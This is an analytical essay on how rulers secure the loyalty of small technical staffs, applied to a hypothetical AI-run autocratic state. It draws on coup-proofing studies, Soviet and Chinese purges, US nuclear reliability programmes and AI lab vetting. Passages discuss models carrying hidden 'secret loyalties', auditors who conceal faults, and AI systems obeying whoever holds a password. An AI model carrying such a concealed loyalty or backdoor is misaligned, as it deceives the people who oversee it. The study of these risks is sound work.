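Gulf monarchies still use foreign forces to protect their rule. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company owned by Erik Prince, founder of the American security firm Blackwater, half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. Bahrain, where a Sunni royal family rules a mainly Shia population, has recruited much of its police from Pakistan and keeps Shia citizens out of its army and security services. Both ruling families are still in power, but that is weak evidence that foreign guards prevent coups. The main threat to Bahrain's rulers in 2011 was mass protest, which foreign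 police may be well suited to suppress, and Saudi troops and Emirati police helped them.

The evidence on foreign guards is therefore a collection of cases, without a dataset like De Bruin's. Foreign guards would appeal to the ruler of an automated state because few would be needed, and hiring twenty foreign engineers would be much easier than hiring a foreign army. But the German commander on the wall needed only to let a few men up to betray his ruler, and an engineer with the right password might need even less help.

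### What a staff of twenty could copy

None of these studies looked at a staff of engineers, so applying them to an automated state is entirely inference. The main question is which coup-proofing methods depend on large numbers of people.

A small clan could fill twenty posts, but ethnic stacking works partly because the soldiers belong to a large group. An Alawite officer in 2011 had to consider what a rebel victory would mean for his village as well as himself, and he could not take the village with him if he fled. Twenty engineers could flee with their families on one aircraft. The ruler could keep the families under guard, but he would then be relying on the engineers' fear of him, which he could instil just as well in strangers.

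Everyone on a small staff would also be the sort of person Roessler found most dangerous to a ruler. The rulers he studied feared the allies who shared control of the weapons, and in a staff of twenty everybody is close to the weapons. If the ruler cut the twenty to ten, he would be purging his inner circle. The ten he dismissed could not raise an ethnic rebellion, but they would leave knowing how his systems worked.

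Counterbalancing is much harder to copy with a staff of twenty, which is too small to form rival battalions. The nearest equivalent is two separate teams, each running its own AI systems, with its own machines and its own share of the drones or police robots. An automated state still needs people for seven jobs, from training the models to auditing them, so two teams with one person per job would take fourteen people, and three would take twenty-one. Adding a deputy for each job, in case somebody falls ill or defects, would bring two teams to twenty-eight. A staff of twenty could probably support two teams, but some jobs would have no deputy, and one person's absence might leave a system unattended.

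Separate teams would still make coordination harder. The ruler could keep them in different cities, and a plotter would have to approach people in both. But De Bruin's cases gave more support to another explanation, that members of the rival force resisted because they expected the new regime to get rid of them. A coup-maker has little use for the old ruler's presidential guard, so its men do not believe his promises. He would need the only ten people who could run half the country's machines, so they could believe his promise to keep them on and would have less reason to resist him. They would have more reason if the two systems did the same work and a new ruler could manage with one. But that would mean paying for everything twice, and a sensible new ruler would want two systems for the same reason the old one did.

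The ruler could instead rely on the machines to resist, by having each system instructed to defend him against the other. But while a presidential guardsman has his own reason to fight, one of the twenty would have to write the machines' instructions. If the same engineer wrote them for both systems, the ruler would not have two independent forces.

The danger of escalation might also be greater, because two AI systems would not switch to the side likely to win, as soldiers often do. If a plotter captured one system, or an engineer's mistake made the other falsely detect a capture, the two might keep fighting until one could no longer fight. A ruler could prevent that by requiring a human order before either system opened fire, but he would then have to worry about who could give or withhold the order.

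## Political loyalty against technical skill

A ruler who picks twenty people for their loyalty may find that none of them can do the work. But under the theory of a loyalty-competence trade-off, capable subordinates are more dangerous to the ruler. Economists have offered two explanations for why ability would make someone disloyal, and each suggests different precautions.

### Why ability might make people disloyal

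Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin gave the earlier explanation in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls it a "toy model" and summarizes its argument that able subordinates tend to see a leader's weaknesses and change sides. The vizier, or chief minister, in the model need not dislike the ruler. An enemy invites him to join a plot, and he has to judge whether it will succeed.

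Suppose that one plot in five would succeed with the vizier's help and the other four would fail regardless. Joining a successful plot is worth 10 to him, joining a failed one costs him 10, and staying out is worth nothing. A vizier who can't tell which plots will succeed would lose 6 on average by joining, so he never joins. If a vizier judges plots correctly nine times in ten, he is right 69 per cent of the time when he thinks a plot will succeed. Joining is then worth about 4 to him on average, so he betrays the ruler. On these numbers, anyone whose judgement is right less than 80 per cent of the time stays loyal.

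The vizier's competence is his ability to judge who is going to win, which is a different skill from training a neural network. An excellent programmer might be very bad at it. But the people who ran a ruler's surveillance would read the intercepted calls and the reports of unrest, so they would learn much of what the vizier has to work out for himself.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, looks instead at what happens to subordinates after the ruler falls. In his model, a subordinate does a job, such as running economic policy, and also chooses how loyal to be, which determines the ruler's chance of survival. The next ruler may hire him. Suppose a post is worth 10, and an able official has a 60 per cent chance of getting one from the next ruler, while a mediocre official has a 10 per cent chance. If the ruler falls,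 the able official loses 4 on average and the mediocre one loses 9. If the effort and danger of saving the ruler amount to a loss of 5 for either official, only the mediocre one will do it.

Rulers who care about performance therefore hire abler people and lose power sooner. Zakharov also finds that rulers hire incompetent people more often when they care more about the distant future. A ruler who plans to stay in power for thirty years should therefore be more willing to hire incompetent officials than one who must fix the budget within months.

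If Egorov and Sonin are right, a ruler should keep his experts ignorant of politics, for example by never letting the engineer who tunes a surveillance model see its output. Under Zakharov's argument, the ruler would also have to make sure nobody else would want the engineer, which is hard when a new ruler would inherit the same machines and need the same person to run them.

Some scholars dispute that rulers prefer incompetent subordinates. McMahon and Slantchev argue that a ruler always gains from skilled guards and should limit their resources instead. In their view, he hires an incompetent guard only when he mistakes him for a competent one. Gehlbach and his co-authors expect rulers to choose people who are neither too weak nor too able, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. In their model, the choice depends on the ruler's own ability. Idi Amin of Uganda, who could not count on winning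 a contest for power, had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister. Kemal Atatürk was a skilled enough politician to rely on the very able İsmet İnönü. By the same logic, a ruler who was much the better politician could safely employ a brilliant engineer without understanding code.

Repression probably leads rulers to value loyalty even more. In a later paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026), Egorov and Sonin argue that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose if he is overthrown. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty, and makes worse decisions because nobody who knows better can stop him.

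### Who joined Argentina's secret police

These models are hard to test. Scharpf and Gläßel note in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* that researchers can barely measure some of the components, and instead ask why less able people would want to join the secret police.

Generals led by Jorge Videla overthrew Argentina's president, Isabel Perón, in March 1976. Intelligence Battalion 601, an army unit, became the regime's main secret police and directed the kidnapping and killing of thousands of people. Scharpf and Gläßel collected the records of all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152 served in the battalion. A typical infantry officer had a 2.5 per cent chance of serving there if he had come top of his class and a 9 per cent chance if he had come bottom.

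Scharpf and Gläßel use the army's promotion system to explain why weak officers joined the battalion. The army forced officers to retire if it repeatedly passed them over, and weak graduates rarely got on to the advanced courses that led to senior rank. Strong officers had no reason to volunteer for such repugnant work, so a weak one could stand out there. Service lasted almost three years on average, and many men then returned to the regular army. The New York Times' *Actually, Democracy Dies in H.R* (2026) reports that they had longer careers, higher salaries and better pensions than similar officers who had never left. Moynihan writes in *The Secret Police Playbook* that the worst performers went to the most brutal departments, where the career reward was greatest.

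Class rank still explains only a little of who joined, since about nine in ten of the men at the bottom never did. The blogger macdonnchada also objects, in *Are You Mediocre?*, that the state intelligence service, the police and compliant judges took part in the repression, and these records don't cover their careers. The bigger difficulty in applying the finding to a ruler with a technical staff is that the work is different. The Argentine junta probably lost little by using weak graduates to kidnap unarmed people, but nobody could staff an AI laboratory with them.

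Scharpf and Gläßel's *Making a Career in Dictatorship* (2026) uses data on 15,000 Argentine officers and challenges the idea that mediocre officers pose no threat to a ruler. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026), some officers with stalled careers took a "detour" through a repressive unit, while others tried "forcing", joining a coup in the hope of doing better under a new leader. Career frustration can therefore lead an officer to torture for the ruler or to plot against him, presumably depending on whether the ruler offers a way up. The usual way up is a "second ladder", which Hertie School, summarising Scharpf and Gläßel's advice to an imaginary autocrat, describes as a well-funded service that is easy to enter and protects its members from punishment.

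A staff of twenty offers almost no chance of promotion. Officers about to be replaced by machines would already have a motive for a coup, on Harkness's account, and they would have no secret police to join instead.

### Red and expert

Communist parties argued openly about loyalty and skill because the experts they inherited mostly came from the classes they had overthrown. During the Russian Civil War, Leon Trotsky recruited tens of thousands of the tsar's former officers into the Red Army. He assigned political commissars to watch them and countersign their orders, and threatened to arrest the families of those who deserted. Some officers changed sides anyway, but the Bolsheviks won. The system let Trotsky use the officers' skill without having to trust them, but it required a second man beside each commander.

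In China people called the two qualities "red" and "expert". In the late 1950s Mao Zedong officially held that everybody should be both, but his campaigns mostly punished the experts. In 1957 the party branded more than half a million people, many of them educated professionals, as rightists. The Great Leap Forward, a drive to transform farming and industry at high speed, began the next year. Local officials had seen what happened to critics, so they reported impossible harvests. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the real figure was about 200 million, and requisitioned grain based on inflated reports. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

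China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had commanded the Chinese forces in the Korean War, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a letter to Mao in 1959. Mao replaced him with Lin Biao, one of the best generals of the Chinese civil war, who had soldiers study Mao's writings and became his official successor. In September 1971 Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country. The party said that he had plotted to kill Mao, though historians still dispute how much Lin knew of any plot. Mao had dismissed Peng over a letter and promoted a man he came to regard as a traitor.

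Stalin's purge of the Soviet armed forces is an extreme case. In 1937 and 1938 his government removed roughly 35,000 officers, shot or imprisoned many of them, and later reinstated about a third. Three of the five marshals died, including Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the army's leading thinker on modern war. Kliment Voroshilov, an old associate of Stalin's and a poor strategist, stayed on as defence commissar. When the army invaded Finland in the winter of 1939, more than 120,000 Soviet soldiers died, compared with about 25,000 Finns. Stalin then replaced Voroshilov and released some of the imprisoned officers, including Konstantin Rokossovsky, who became one of the best Soviet commanders of the Second World War.

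The purge was only one reason for the army's failures. The army was growing several times over in these years and would have run short of trained officers anyway. But fear clearly affected what Stalin heard. Filipp Golikov took over military intelligence in 1940, after Stalin had several previous chiefs shot. In March 1941, three months before Germany invaded, Golikov passed on warnings of a German attack that spring and advised treating them as disinformation, which Stalin already believed they were.

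Stalin himself survived all this. Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the leadership, wrote in his memoirs that a group of leaders went to see Stalin about a week after the invasion to ask him to lead a new defence committee, and that he seemed to expect them to arrest him. The story may have been embellished, but nobody tried to remove him, and a ruler who cared only about keeping his office might conclude that the purge had worked.

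### Nuclear scientists

Stalin left his physicists alone, at least by his standards. In August 1945 he put Lavrenty Beria, who had run his secret police for years, in charge of building an atomic bomb. Beria accepted Yuli Khariton as chief designer, although ordinary vetting would have ruled him out because he was not a party member, had studied in Cambridge and had lost his father in a Soviet camp.

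In 1949 party ideologists planned a conference to condemn parts of modern physics, including relativity and quantum mechanics, but the organisers cancelled it. According to a much-repeated story, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, had told Beria that there would be no bomb without those theories, and Stalin told Beria to leave the physicists in peace because they could always shoot them later. Soviet geneticists, who were not needed for the bomb, had no such protection. In 1948 Stalin had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose ideas about heredity were false but politically welcome, and the authorities closed down genetics as a science.

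The physicists probably did better because Stalin could check their results. Need alone does not explain the difference, since he needed food as well as bombs. A test would show whether a bomb worked, as the first Soviet test did in August 1949, but Lysenko could blame a bad harvest on the weather, and officials could falsify the figures. Beria could also check his scientists' work, without understanding it himself, against secrets that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb project, had passed to Soviet intelligence.

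China's weapons scientists received similar but less reliable treatment. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw their work, backed rules in 1961 that reserved five-sixths of a scientist's working time for research, which limited political meetings. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, during the Cultural Revolution. But the premier, Zhou Enlai, ordered better protection for key scientists only after members of a political faction beat Yao Tongbin, a specialist in rocket materials, to death in June 1968.

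Giving scientists such latitude can go badly wrong, as Pakistan found with its star scientist, A.Q. Khan. But it was safer for Stalin and Mao than it would be for the ruler of an automated state. Andrei Sakharov, who did more than anyone to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, became the country's best-known dissident, but he could not turn a warhead on the Kremlin because other people guarded the weapons. An engineer who built a ruler's AI system and went on running it would have direct control over it.

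### China's purged commanders and military AI

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026) calls them the last two men at the top of the military with substantial operational experience. Five of the six members whom the party leader, Xi Jinping, appointed to the commission in 2022 are no longer on it. When Lim wrote in August, the commission consisted of Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career investigator of misconduct who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites one estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key posts have permanent holders.

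Outsiders don't know why the two generals were purged. The ministry cited serious violations of discipline and law, and some analysts think they had clashed with Xi over how fast the military could modernise. The removal of experienced men fits the loyalty-competence trade-off, but the rest of the purge fits less well. Zhang Youxia's father had served alongside Xi's in the civil war, and Xi had kept Zhang on past the usual retirement age. He Weidong and Miao Hua, whom the party expelled in October 2025, had risen through army units in Fujian, where Xi spent 17 years as an official. Xi seems to have chosen these men partly because he trusted them. Scharpf and Gläßel note that a leader can observe competence but not loyalty, and Xi may have reached the same conclusion.

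Lim thinks Xi's distrust of his officers caused both the purge and the military's investment in AI. He builds on a March 2026 Foreign Affairs article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They concluded that the leadership may want AI decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

To see whether the military endorses replacing commanders with AI, Lim searched more than 145,000 articles that its official newspaper, the People's Liberation Army Daily, published between January 2018 and June 2026. He found almost no support for the idea. The number of articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision or the responsibility rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but much of that increase reflects the growth in articles mentioning AI, from 967 to 2,513. Per 100 articles mentioning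 AI, the number with such statements rose only from about 5 to 6.

His more important argument is that if officers exaggerate their units' readiness because they have watched their superiors disappear, any AI system that relies on their reports will learn from those exaggerations. Suppose that 60 of 100 brigades are ready for war and that half of the other 40 falsely report that they are. The system will then learn that brigades with worn-out tanks and too few mechanics are often ready, and the readiness percentages it gives Xi will be too high. The commission evidently knows that officers do this, because its new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results".

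The newspaper's writers often discuss skewed training data in technical detail. They used the Chinese term for data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. But Lim found no article that linked fear of the purges to false reports and false reports to bad AI.

Lim acknowledges that his keyword counts show how often writers framed an issue in a certain way, not what each article meant. Because the commission controls the newspaper, its articles cannot show what officers privately believe. The newspaper does not discuss the problem, perhaps because nobody has noticed it or because nobody is allowed to print it, and Lim says he cannot tell which from open sources. He also limits his argument to systems that depend on human reports, so it does not cover software that tracks submarines or picks out targets, which learns mainly from sensors.

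The claim about Xi's motives is weaker than the claim about data. Armies that trust their officers also buy AI, and the Chinese military was already writing heavily about it in 2018, years before most of these removals. Software may partly solve the data problem. If a brigade reports 500 hours of tank training but drew only enough fuel for 200, software could flag the difference more cheaply than an inspector could, unless the fuel records are false too.

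According to Lim, Joel Wuthnow thinks the disruption is temporary. He expects the greater danger in the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders will arrive with less standing to contradict Xi's optimism about war. The Soviet case gives this view some support, since the Red Army recovered its skill within a few years, although it took a disastrous war to persuade Stalin to listen to his generals. Lim counters that Xi could have filled the commission's empty seats at a single party meeting but had not done so. Wuthnow and Lim may not disagree much about AI, because talented generals who dare not contradict Xi would also send him flattering reports.

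### Where the trade-off would remain

AI may not free a ruler from the trade-off between loyalty and skill. In the models of Egorov and Sonin and of Zakharov, able people are dangerous because of what they could gain from another ruler. A machine has nothing to gain from a change of ruler, but if it obeys whoever holds the password, any new ruler would keep it.

AI could also make loyal people more useful. Suppose one adult in 1,000 could run the ruler's models unaided. If his clan had 10,000 adults, ten of them would be suitable, too few for a staff of twenty. If AI assistants made the work easy enough for one adult in 50, the clan would have 200 suitable members, and he could choose the twenty he trusted most. But an assistant that could help a less able relative run a model could probably also help him judge whether the ruler was about to fall, the ability that makes Egorov and Sonin's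 vizier dangerous. The ruler could block such questions on the palace's computers, but he could hardly block them on every phone a relative might borrow.

Stalin's treatment of the physicists suggests where a ruler could safely put skill first. If a data centre loses power, he will know, so he can hire the best electrical engineer and judge the engineer by results. He would not know if an auditor had overlooked a secret loyalty in a model, so he would want an auditor he trusted. But a trusted auditor is no use to him without the skill to find secret loyalties. The trade-off between loyalty and skill would therefore be worst when choosing the few people who audit the models, train them or write their instructions. Gunitsky and Schneier expect a ruler to depend on these experts.

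An autocrat might be able to pay for some of these jobs twice. Zakharov (2018), in *Resource curse in autocracies*, notes that a competent appointee can help an autocrat strengthen his hold on power without giving up much economic growth. If AI raised output in the same way, he could spend part of the gain on a second set of auditors who did not know about the first, much as Beria checked his physicists' work against intelligence from Fuchs. He could also have someone plant a fault in a model and see which auditors reported it. This would show which auditors were skilled enough to find a hidden loyalty, but an auditor who found every planted fault could still keep quiet about a real one.

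## Vetting nuclear weapons crews

A ruler who cannot judge an auditor's honesty from his work could instead look into his debts, his drinking and his friends. The United States has done this for decades with the people who handle its nuclear weapons. Its Personnel Reliability Program is probably the best-documented attempt by any state to vet a critical workforce closely, because the government publishes the rules and the number of people removed is public for some years. The programme is good at removing people who drink, take drugs or break rules, but it is much less clear whether it would catch a plotter.

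### From candidate to crew member

The rules are in the Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which the department amended in May 2022. ClearanceJobs (2025), a news site for people with security clearances, still treated it as current in September 2025.

Whether a job falls under the programme depends mainly on access to the weapons and technical knowledge of them. A missile launch officer has both, so his post is "critical". A crane operator who moves a weapon without knowing how it works holds a "controlled" post, and a cook on the same base needs no certification. The programme also covers some people who never touch a weapon, such as those who issue keys or prepare targeting material. It applies to civilians and contractors as well as soldiers. By the same test, people who train or write instructions for an automated state's models would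 hold critical posts, and a guard inside the data centre would hold a controlled one.

A candidate for a critical post needs a background investigation that meets the standard for a Top Secret clearance and is normally no more than five years old. Medical staff review his health records. A certifying official then reads his personnel file, interviews him in person and decides whether he is dependable, competent, emotionally stable and of sound judgement. The official must also be satisfied of his "allegiance to the United States" and his positive attitude to nuclear weapons duty. The candidate must also take drug tests. If a unit needs him urgently, the official can certify him before the investigation ends, but two people certified this way may not form a two-person team.

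Once a crew member is certified, the certifying official must keep observing him often and consistently. The crew member agrees to let officials see his medical, police, employment and credit records, which also cover his life off duty. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, and people with access to the most sensitive command systems also face random polygraph tests. Everyone in the programme must report anything about himself or a colleague that might affect reliability, such as being unable to pay debts or suddenly becoming rich.

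The certifying official can suspend someone without starting to remove him, for three months at first and a year at most. Permanent removal, or decertification, requires written reasons within 15 working days and the agreement of a more senior reviewing official. Decertification is mandatory for some findings, including drug dealing, failed treatment for alcoholism, and ever having taken a drug that could cause flashbacks. The certifying official's loss of confidence in the person is also sufficient grounds.

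The reviewing official vets the certifying official but does not need to hold a post that the programme covers. Any chain of vetting has to end with someone it does not vet. In a staff of twenty, that would be the ruler or someone he trusted for other reasons, and either might know too little about AI to judge what a colleague had reported.

### The Energy Department's stricter version

The Energy Department, whose plants and laboratories build and maintain the warheads, runs its own scheme under the *Human Reliability Program* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. Staff in the scheme must requalify every year through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment that includes an interview with a psychologist, an evaluation by management and a check of their security file. They take a psychological test on entry and every third year. They also take random drug and alcohol tests at least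 once a year, and must report within two hours of being told to. Anyone off sick for five days must see one of the programme's medical staff before returning to normal duties. Officials must resolve any doubt about a person against him.

Temporary removal does not by itself stop anyone's pay, which presumably makes people more willing to admit to a problem. Staff who expected to lose their jobs for seeing a psychiatrist might avoid one, and the people running the programme would know less about them.

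Before adding a new kind of post to the programme, a manager has to consider whether other controls would make the addition unnecessary, and adopt them if practicable. A ruler could easily copy this rule. It may be easier to take away an engineer's ability to do harm alone than to find out whether he wants to.

In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule under which these regulations would expire five years after July 2026 unless the department renewed them. The department was adding expiry dates to many of its regulations, most of them one year away, but gave this programme more time because it protects staff, facilities and nuclear material.

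### How many people the programme removed

Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, obtained the Defense Department's annual totals for 1975 to 1990. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, gives figures that include these:

| Year | People in the programme | Removed during the year | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
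| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The programme shrank by 44 per cent because the armed forces had fewer weapons at fewer sites and because automated alarms and surveillance had replaced some of the guards. This is an early, modest example of machines reducing the number of people a state has to vet.

The share removed also fell. Abrams attributes this mainly to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. In surveys, the proportion of personnel who had used drugs in the previous month fell from 27 per cent in 1980 to about 14 per cent in 1985. Vetting seems to have worked best against drug use, which laboratory tests can detect.

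Officials removed about 66,000 people over the sixteen years. Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of removals, mental or character traits for 20, courts martial and similar offences for 16, poor attitude for 15, alcohol for 11 and negligence for 8. Disloyalty was not a separate category, although a few of those removed for other reasons may have been disloyal.

Officials found and removed 1,900 people from the nuclear forces during 1990. Abrams concluded that at least that many unstable people were serving at any one time, but his figures don't support this. Some of the 1,900 were removed for poor attitude or negligence, and the number whom officials missed could be much larger or smaller. The removals also can't show whether vetting makes betrayal less likely. Nobody is known to have launched an American nuclear weapon without authority, but the weapons also have locks and two-person rules,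 and there is no unvetted force for comparison.

At the 1990 rate, a staff of twenty would lose somebody about every 21 months. The Air Force could bring in another officer, but a ruler might lose one of the two people who understood his surveillance system, so he might be tempted to keep people who failed vetting. Nuclear commanders already faced a weaker version of this temptation. Abrams reports that some who were short of men used mentally unstable ones for short-term duties, and that a commander might tolerate drug use because strict enforcement would remove people he needed. Abrams also found that the rules had come to describe the programme as a peacetime one that might be impractical to follow in war. A ruler would be likely to make the same exception in a crisis, when plotters were most active.

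### What colleagues did not report

Vetting can miss serious problems, as it did with four men linked to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. In the year from January 1989, one of them, an 18-year-old guard, killed himself on duty, and each of the others murdered at least two people. All four had been certified, and recent reviews had found nothing wrong.

Colleagues of two of them had seen warning signs. The guard had talked about killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who died in Vietnam. Shyam Drizpaul, who helped operate the missile controls on a submarine, drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and said he was a trained assassin. Nobody told his superiors, according to a later Navy investigation. Abrams wanted doctors who knew what job each candidate would do to examine all of them, using standard psychological tests. The Energy Department now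 requires all of this, while the Defense Department's manual still lets medical staff rely on health records if these are adequate. But an examination might not have revealed what Drizpaul told his shipmates.

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, colleagues kept quiet on a much larger scale. Its launch officers, mostly in their twenties, took regular missile proficiency tests. Four junior officers, whom investigators called "librarians", texted answers to others, including a photograph of a classified answer, according to PBS. Three of the four were also suspected of illegal drug activity, despite the programme's drug tests.

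The Air Force learned of the cheating by accident, when agents looking into drugs found test material on officers' phones (Harper 2014, *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*). The official report acknowledged that the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden (Newstalk KGVO, *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*). Counts vary with who is included. Jacobson (2014), in *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal*, gives 79 missile officers who cheated, or knew and said nothing. The base had roughly 190 launch officers (Air & Space Forces Magazine 2014, *Cheating at Malmstrom*), so about two in five kept the secret.

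If each of the 79 had decided independently, with a 5 per cent chance of reporting the others, there would have been a 98 per cent chance that at least one came forward. Apparently nobody did, so either the chance was far lower or, more plausibly, each man's silence depended on everybody else's. A launch officer who informed on his friends still had to share a bunker with them. About three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, and Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, thought they had probably adopted standards they found on arrival, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

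Officers needed 90 per cent to pass the tests, but Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, said they felt they needed 100 because commanders used the scores to decide promotions. Morale was poor before officers reached Montana, and none of the 15 trainees in one focus group wanted to be a missile officer. The Air Force removed nine commanders at the base, none of whom had taken part in the cheating, and let the head of the missile wing retire. Dumas (2001) had already warned that boredom, isolation and stress make nuclear crews less reliable, and that giving responsibility to a group does not by itself protect against error or malice.

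Cheating on a test is very different from treason. Everyone involved in the cheating gained a little, and no one had much reason to inform. Members of a plot against a ruler would be far more frightened, and the ruler would pay well for information. But small offences can make larger ones easier. Saddam Hussein bound his security officers to himself by involving them in his crimes, and cheating bound the officers at Malmstrom to one another. If all twenty members of a staff had covered up some minor tampering, a plotter among them could threaten to expose anyone who refused to help.

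### "Not in my organization"

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the political scientists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan examine why well-guarded organisations miss the danger inside them. They begin with the belief that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. Casinos and diamond mines assume that some of their employees will steal, but intelligence agencies and nuclear organisations see their staff as a carefully chosen elite. They praise its loyalty so often that managers come to believe in it. Yet insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

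The examples closest to a ruler's position involve bodyguards. In June 1984 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. After death threats, her security service prepared for an attack from outside her house. Officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because the move would damage her claim to be secular. On 31 October two Sikh guards killed her. One was new, and the other, Beant Singh, was a long-serving guard and her favourite. His years of good service did not predict how he would react to the temple operation four months earlier. In 2011 a security guard who had worked for the Karzai family for seven years killed Ahmed Wali Karzai, the Afghan president's brother.

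Bunn and Sagan attribute some vetting mistakes to the "halo effect", the habit of assuming that people we like are trustworthy. A ruler who knew all twenty of his staff would be more prone to it than a general commanding 20,000 strangers. Adding guards may not help, since guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts in a database of guarded non-nuclear sites.

Their second warning is that background checks can miss insider threats. Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at a Russian nuclear plant in Podolsk before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests. An honest person can also become dangerous under pressure. In the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast, thieves held the families of two managers hostage to make them open a vault that neither could open alone. Prosecutors accused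 one manager of taking part in the plot, but he was acquitted. A ruler who keeps his engineers' children in the country to guarantee the engineers' loyalty also shows foreign intelligence services whom to threaten, if they can reach the children.

Bunn and Sagan also describe how organisations ignore obvious warnings. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas after years of openly defending suicide bombers to his colleagues and superiors. His superiors had kept giving him good reviews because removing him would have been slow and awkward, and the army was short of psychiatrists. Each post kept its more detailed files on him locally and destroyed them when he moved on. A staff of twenty would be too small to lose records that way. But if the army kept Hasan partly because psychiatrists were scarce, a ruler would be even slower to act against the only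 person who could retrain his models.

### Reliable to whom?

The Energy Department's regulations define reliability as "an individual's ability to adhere to security and safety rules and regulations". The Defense Department also asks for allegiance, but to the country rather than to whoever governs it. An officer who is sober, solvent and follows the rules may still hate the president, and neither department's programme checks for this.

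Vetting crews for reliability leaves a serious gap for a ruler who fears a coup. A reliable officer will carry out an authenticated order whoever sends it, so he would obey a plotter who had captured the codes as faithfully as he had obeyed the ruler. Respect for rules can also lead an officer to betray a ruler who breaks them. Frederic Whitehurst, whose complaints exposed the FBI's unsound forensic tests, was careful about procedure.

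A reliability screen can also remove people a government might want to keep. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. A democracy might want somebody like Hering on a launch crew, since Chatham House warns that unquestioning obedience to procedure can stop people from using their judgement in a crisis. An autocrat would be glad to lose him, but the same screen would also remove a devoted cousin who drank too much, and the autocrat might value the cousin's loyalty more than his sobriety.

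Some other nuclear states have put more weight on politics. Abrams reports that the Soviet Union chose recruits for its missile forces partly by their political record, and that Russians, barely half the population, held most of the sensitive nuclear posts. China looked for political reliability and, for jobs that needed little skill, preferred rural recruits, who were more orthodox. In 1991 Britain gave its nuclear crews only the usual military checks. Pakistan set up a reliability programme after the exposure of A.Q. Khan's smuggling network.

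A ruler could screen the same people for both loyalty and reliability, but each test would shrink the pool. If one skilled candidate in four passed each test, and the results were unrelated, only one in sixteen would pass both, so he would need 320 skilled candidates to fill twenty posts. If he had only a hundred, about six would pass both tests, but 25 would pass each one. He would have to drop one test to fill the posts, and a ruler who feared a coup more than a breakdown would probably drop the reliability test and accept candidates with drinking problems.

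### Vetting at AI companies

AI companies already employ people who could copy or alter a valuable model. In 2025 Anthropic began requiring two people to approve access to the weights of its most capable models. But the security standard it was meeting did not cover threats from the most sophisticated insiders, including employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights. A reliability programme is meant to watch these people. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its vetting of staff after worries about foreign spying.

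Governments have asked for some vetting too. Signatories to the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, and to train staff to recognise and report insider threats. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from tampering or theft, including by their own people, but lets them choose the method.

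The European code covers roughly the first stage of the Pentagon's programme and part of the duty to report colleagues. It does not require annual recertification, credit checks or access to medical records. A company would struggle to demand these because engineers who dislike them can quickly move to a competitor, whereas a missile officer cannot simply resign. An autocrat could ignore privacy law, but the best engineers might emigrate before he had finished vetting them.

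The Commerce Department's export order of June 2026 was the bluntest screen, and it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Nationality is much quicker to check than character, and the Pentagon's programme had already excluded immigrants without citizenship by 1991. But citizenship is as crude a guide to a person's loyalty as tribe was for Saddam. A company or ruler that relied on foreign engineers could also lose much of its expertise in an afternoon.

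## Locks that withhold authority from custodians

Officials vet a missile crew to find out whether any of its members would misuse the missile. Their trustworthiness matters less if the missile will not work without a code that somebody else holds. Technical measures of this kind, called use control, let a state hand a weapon to custodians, the people who hold or operate it, without giving them the power to fire it. A ruler who still distrusted his twenty engineers after vetting them would want something similar for his AI systems.

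### Always and never

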